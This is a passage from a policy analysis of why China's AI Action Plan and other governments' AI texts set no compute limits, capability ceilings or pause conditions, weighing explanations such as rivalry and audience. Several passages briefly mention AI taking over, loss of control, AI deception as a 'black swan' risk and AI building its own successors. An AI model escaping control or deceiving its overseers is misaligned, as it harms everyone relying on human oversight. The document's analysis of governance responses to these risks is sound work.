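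The firmest promises to halt development or deployment have come from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If they could not bring the risk below a threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Z.ai had therefore accepted a real pause condition 14 months before the Action Plan. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own models and risks only its reputation if it breaks the promise.

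In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared trigger for companies. Kaplan explains that laboratories would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and falls as models improve. Each laboratory would commit not to go below a given loss until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

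Pretraining loss is a better measure than compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs. However, Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, would have the same pretraining loss despite the gap in their hacking skills. Kaplan therefore thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

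Anthropic provided a practical example that same month, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei also proposed a 14-day wait before new models may help build their successors.

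| Part of a pause rule | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic alone |
| What triggered it? | The company's view that its safeguards fell short of a higher standard |
| How long does it last? | At least six weeks |
| What ends it? | The company's satisfaction with its progress |
| What if the company resumes too early? | No stated penalty |

The delay was unusual because it held back training, whereas Z.ai's two-week wait had held back only a release. It is less clear how much the delay achieved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and on those figures it would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous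 capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both assessments can be right, because a delay can set one company back significantly while barely slowing the field, especially when that company continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors don't slow down.

The delay does not mean that Anthropic supports a general pause either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside companies and "speed limits" on self-improvement.

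Two other members of the AI Futures Project have proposed slowing AI without halting any particular model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move computing power from research into new capabilities to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. In their example, capabilities research starts with 64% of a company's computing power. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. The proposal includes a numerical limit and a way to verify it, which makes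 it more complete than anything governments had adopted, but it depends on companies disclosing how they use their computing power.

### The same gaps in other governments' texts

Most other governments had not written such limits into their plans either. The closest comparison is the White House plan of the same week, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison by several experts, lists the American plan's three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure in the United States, and international diplomacy on exports, standards and security. The first two closely resemble items 2 and 4 of the Chinese plan. *Reading between the lines* also notes that both governments promised energy infrastructure to speed up AI.

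The American plan is clearer about dangers. It warns that the most powerful systems may help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and calls for the government to test frontier models for these risks. It does not state what test result would keep a model off the market. It also sets no maximum size for an American training run and no condition under which a company must stop.

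The UN's Global Digital Compact sets no limits on compute, capability or pace either, though it supports human oversight of AI. Item 11 of the Chinese plan promises to carry out the Compact, so China has indirectly committed itself to human oversight, but not to any such limits.

By September 2026, models were far stronger and politicians had seen several alarming incidents. That month, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord was still a voluntary agreement, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump backed more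 data centres at the same time (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

| Text | Compute limit | Capability ceiling | Pause condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Action Plan, 2025 | None; calls for more computing power | None; calls for a testing system | None; promotes emergency response |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | None at home; export controls on chips | None; government tests for severe risks | None |
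| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | None | None; supports human oversight | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | None reported | None reported; audits | None reported |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | None; duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | None; bans on some uses of AI | None in advance; the Commission may order a recall |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None | Each company sets its own | Yes, if a company cannot reduce the risk enough |

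China is therefore not alone in omitting these limits. Of the five government texts in the table, only the EU's law imposes binding duties based on the size of a training run, and it sets no maximum size. The only text with a pause condition is one that companies wrote for themselves.

The governments differ in how much they do short of setting a limit. The White House accord soon had deadlines, which the Chinese plan never did. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. An auditor could one day check compliance with a compute limit or a pause. Amodei also credits the White House with taking steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China.

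Governments can write precise rules about computing power when they want to restrain another country. The American export rules of October 2023 required a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is based on the chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. The rules bound exporters, made a government department responsible for checking compliance and carried criminal penalties. The US AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of such controls and for pressure on allies to match them.

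## Competing explanations for the missing limits

Chinese officials do not appear to have explained publicly why the Action Plan sets no limits on AI development. Five explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Each can be checked against other texts or later events.

| Explanation | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | A text addressed to every country has to avoid anything divisive | Similar texts that do contain limits |
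| Priorities | The plan's audience wants access to AI, not restrictions | The same silence in front of a different audience |
| Rivalry | A country that is catching up won't accept a freeze | A kind of limit that would help China catch up |
| Sequence | Beijing settles rules at home before offering them abroad | Diplomatic texts that ran ahead of domestic rules, or ignored them |
| Belief | The leadership doesn't fear losing control of AI | Growing fear, and still no limits |

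### A text for everybody

One explanation is that China left out limits to avoid objections. It addressed the plan to all governments and companies, and a proposed limit would have given at least the American ones a reason to object. Yao comes closest to stating this explanation in Fudan University's July 2026 report on AI governance in the year after the plan. Yao argues that a uniform, strict regime is unlikely to be feasible soon because countries differ so much in science, industry and social preferences, and advises governments to lower their expectations and look for a "maximum common denominator".

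The same passage also undermines the explanation. Yao expects governments to agree most easily on "negative constraints", things they all accept nobody should do, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. If the Action Plan was written to win wide agreement, it should therefore contain some prohibitions, but it has none and does not mention disinformation or cyberattacks.

Non-binding conference texts can include numbers. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political statement that the UN climate conference "took note" of, recognized that global warming should stay below 2°C. The figure bound nobody, but it gave later negotiators a number to argue about. The Action Plan could likewise have suggested a level of computing power as an aspirational limit, so being a non-binding text explains only why it has no enforceable one.

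Yao wants "non-negotiable red lines" where human survival and strategic stability are at stake, and flexible rules for innovation and economic development. The unacceptable risks include breakdowns of highly autonomous systems, misjudgements by autonomous weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on power grids, financial systems and space systems. Training a frontier model is innovation but could also lead to several of these disasters, and Yao doesn't settle which rules should apply to it. The proposed remedies are mostly tracing, liability and a human override. They would help investigators find whoever caused a blackout, but they wouldn't establish when a laboratory should stop training.

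The Fudan report also warns against acting too early. Because nobody agrees on how to recognize artificial general intelligence, governments might miss its arrival, or tighten the rules in fear of something that hasn't happened and lose the economic benefits. Yao calls this a Collingridge dilemma, after the scholar David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it does. Yao treats the two mistakes as roughly equal. Yet the report warns that the harms of a deeply embedded technology may be impossible to reverse, whereas a government can usually loosen a rule that proves too strict. This difference favours early limits, unless a rival would use the lost time to gain a lasting lead.

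### An audience of buyers

China's offers are aimed at countries without frontier laboratories, which means most of the world. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote after the July 2026 conference that policymakers in Washington "are not the target audience." Yao expects the governance debate to move beyond preventing risks to making AI "truly accessible, affordable and well-used" in more countries.

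The plan's timing fits this explanation. Yao notes that the February 2025 Paris summit turned from safety towards innovation and investment, and that the United Kingdom and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. Both did so before the plan appeared. Someone drafting a text for Shanghai that summer could reasonably have concluded that few governments were asking for limits.

But poorer countries might not have minded a limit. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would not stop any project in Togo or Laos, where nobody could afford such a run. It would mainly hold back the foreign companies these countries fear depending on. They might still dislike the precedent, because a limit that only two countries can reach today could constrain others later. The wish for access explains why the drafters wrote so much about data centres and training courses, but it is a weaker explanation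 for why they left limits out.

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump held a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, after which both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned an AI dialogue for November. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The reported outcomes included no limit on AI development. This suggests that China's silence on limits isn't confined to texts for developing countries, but it doesn't show which government would have refused a limit, since the Trump administration didn't want one either.

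### A freeze or a ceiling

In a July article for Euronews, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) wrote that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had just petitioned the American government to help pace the industry. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Countries don't typically agree to slow down when their models are that close.

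China's position in chips is much weaker, and a freeze would preserve that disadvantage. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI processors were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newest chips, which they use through partners abroad.

A ceiling on the size of training runs, unlike a freeze, would let the country that is behind catch up. Suppose the largest American training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest Chinese one 10²⁶, and both grow fourfold each year. A freeze today would make the fivefold gap permanent. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would stop American growth after six months and Chinese growth after about 20, when the two would be level. A country with less computing power therefore has a selfish reason to propose a high ceiling, though it would benefit less if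 the leader had better algorithms.

China has not proposed a limit on computing power, and rivalry may still explain why. Inspectors enforcing a limit would need a list of the large computing clusters that each country's companies use. If Chinese companies declared the clusters they rent abroad, Washington would learn which ones to cut off. Proposing a limit would also concede that governments may restrict computing power for safety, which is close to the American case for export controls. Chinese planners may also hope to take the lead and want no limit when they do. These are inferences, but they fit China's behaviour better than the idea that a follower can only lose from a limit.

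### Chinese replies to calls for a slowdown

Chinese responses in 2026 show how closely Beijing connects proposals to slow AI with efforts to hold China back. On 14 May, Anthropic called on the United States to slow China's AI development. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributed this call to the threat that cheap Chinese competition posed to Anthropic's business. Anthropic's models reportedly cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

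On 4 June, three weeks after the May article, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years. It proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together if each could verify what the others were doing. The next day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about rivalry with the United States, but not about the pause. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026).

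The fullest Chinese reply came from the Fudan University centre behind the July report. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) shares four authors with that report, including Yao. It raises three practical objections to a pause:

- Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm.
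- AI would advance by several generations while governments negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so no agreement could cover them all.

The objection about algorithms is serious, because better algorithms shrink the training runs that inspectors would have to find. The other objections are weaker. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is hard to hide and far beyond the capacity of a start-up or a university, and slow negotiations are a reason to start early or agree on an interim measure.

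The centre also questions Anthropic's motives. The company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week later, and proposed the pause three days after that. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Anthropic released two new models five days after its own proposal, and according to the Financial Times it had sent six engineers to help America's National Security Agency use its Mythos model.

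A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this shows that the warning was false. In November, Anthropic also delayed training its next model, which made the charge that it asked others to slow down without committing to do so itself look weaker. But the suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic had asked Washington to slow China down.

The centre's broadest claim is that no state "is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". If that is right, it applies to China as much as to the United States. But states have restricted themselves when others did the same. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic cited as a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed whole classes of weapons and let each other's inspectors watch. The centre replies that missile technology was stable, while AI changes within months. That is a good reason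 to let governments revise limits quickly, but not to have no limits.

The September replies were more official and less detailed. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei argued that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". He also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, arguing that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

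According to Xinhua's account in Chinese, the reporter had mentioned that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for companies to slow frontier development. Guo did not say whether China thought a slowdown was a good idea, but attacked the portrayal of China as a threat and asked everyone to keep AI open, inclusive and beneficial. Beijing therefore clearly rejected the terms on which Amodei offered a slowdown.

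Castillo and Chan quote Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society on the difficulty of cooperation. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power, Lee asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Rivalry is just as visible on the American side. A day before Guo spoke, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

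### Rules at home first

China can hardly offer limits on AI abroad when it hasn't settled them at home, and its internet regulator has been in no hurry to do so. According to Geopolitechs, the government has grown more cautious about AI rules since an earlier wave of policy enthusiasm, and a lively academic debate has had little influence on policy. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI but no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI sees this as part of a strategy of adding AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate one.

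However, Chinese diplomatic texts have often addressed issues before domestic ones. Xi's 2023 Initiative called for human control of AI two years before TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle, and TC260's 2026 framework took its wording on the subject from Xi's speech that July. The Action Plan also omitted China's existing domestic filing requirement for public AI services.

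Few limits were being prepared domestically either. The 2025 version of TC260's framework warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from such models, a countermeasure the Carnegie Endowment found unsatisfying. Chinese companies had not gone much further. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, the company pledges with a pause condition, had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide.

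The sequence explanation has the least support of the five so far. It would look much stronger if a binding limit on dangerous abilities entered Chinese law and then appeared in a Chinese proposal to the UN. Concordia AI reported that in October 2026 experts were circulating draft AI laws.

### Fear of losing control

Graylin thinks proposals built around loss of control are unlikely to win support from the Chinese authorities. Joint work against people who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons has better prospects. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. People who expect AI to be a very capable worker will see less need for a way to stop it in an emergency than people who expect it to outwit its makers.

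By the summer of 2026 there was more evidence of fear among China's top leaders. Xi spoke of loss of control in July, and Paul Triolo, who was at the conference, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. "Security" here may refer mostly to spies and hackers, as the word *anquan* often does.

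The two plans that China issued at the July conference nevertheless set no reported limits on compute, capability or pace. Official concern had grown without producing limits, which counts against officials' beliefs about risk as the main explanation. This evidence is imperfect because the plans were probably complete before Xi spoke, and a few months is little time to change policy. Still, fear alone doesn't seem to produce limits anywhere. The Fudan report lists loss of control, deception by AI and even machine consciousness as possible "black swan" events, but does not propose a limit on training. American executives who warn of catastrophe keep building stronger models.

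Rivalry is the best single explanation for the missing limits, because it applies to every audience and doesn't depend on how worried the leadership is. The drafters' wish to please developing countries explains much of what they wrote about instead. The leadership's low concern in 2025 probably made the limits easy to omit, as the plan left out even the older, milder wording on human control.

### Whether a call for a framework shows willingness to accept limits

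The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reads the same Chinese statements more hopefully. In a July 2026 memo, MIRI counts the Action Plan among the promising signals because item 10 calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". MIRI also notes that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 summit statement on AI safety, and that Andrew Yao, a leader of the safety association CnAISDA, has warned of "existential risks".

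Like MIRI, Hajdari cites the Bletchley Declaration, but finds no sign that Beijing wants to slow its own AI development. MIRI claims that China is willing to engage and wants to coordinate, and the September agreement on an incident channel supports this. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want to talk about AI without wanting to limit its development.

There is very little about limits in the phrase MIRI quotes. Item 10 goes on to list risk grades, testing and emergency response, and a framework could consist entirely of these measures. The words "widely recognized" even suggest that limits are less likely, since the framework would lose some supporters with each added restriction.

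A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing would accept a limit on AI development. If it would, it would almost certainly call for a framework, say with a probability of 95%. But a government that would refuse any limit might call for one as well, because doing so is free and looks responsible. Put that probability at 80%. After hearing the call, the observer should raise the estimate to

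(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23,

or 23%. An offer to let foreign inspectors count the chips in Chinese data centres would be far more informative. If a willing government had a 30% chance of making that offer and an unwilling one only 2%, the same sum would give 79%. The inputs are invented, but the difference between the results comes from the cost of the gesture, and the Action Plan contains no costly ones.

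Showing "no sign" of wanting to slow down is also different from refusing to. The United States does not appear to have formally offered China a mutual limit, and the best-known proposal, Amodei's, came from a company and was tied to continued chip restrictions. The people Graylin met in Shanghai most often asked for Chinese firms to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, and some wanted access to chips made by Taiwan's TSMC. To find out whether China would accept a limit, the American government could offer one of these concessions in return.
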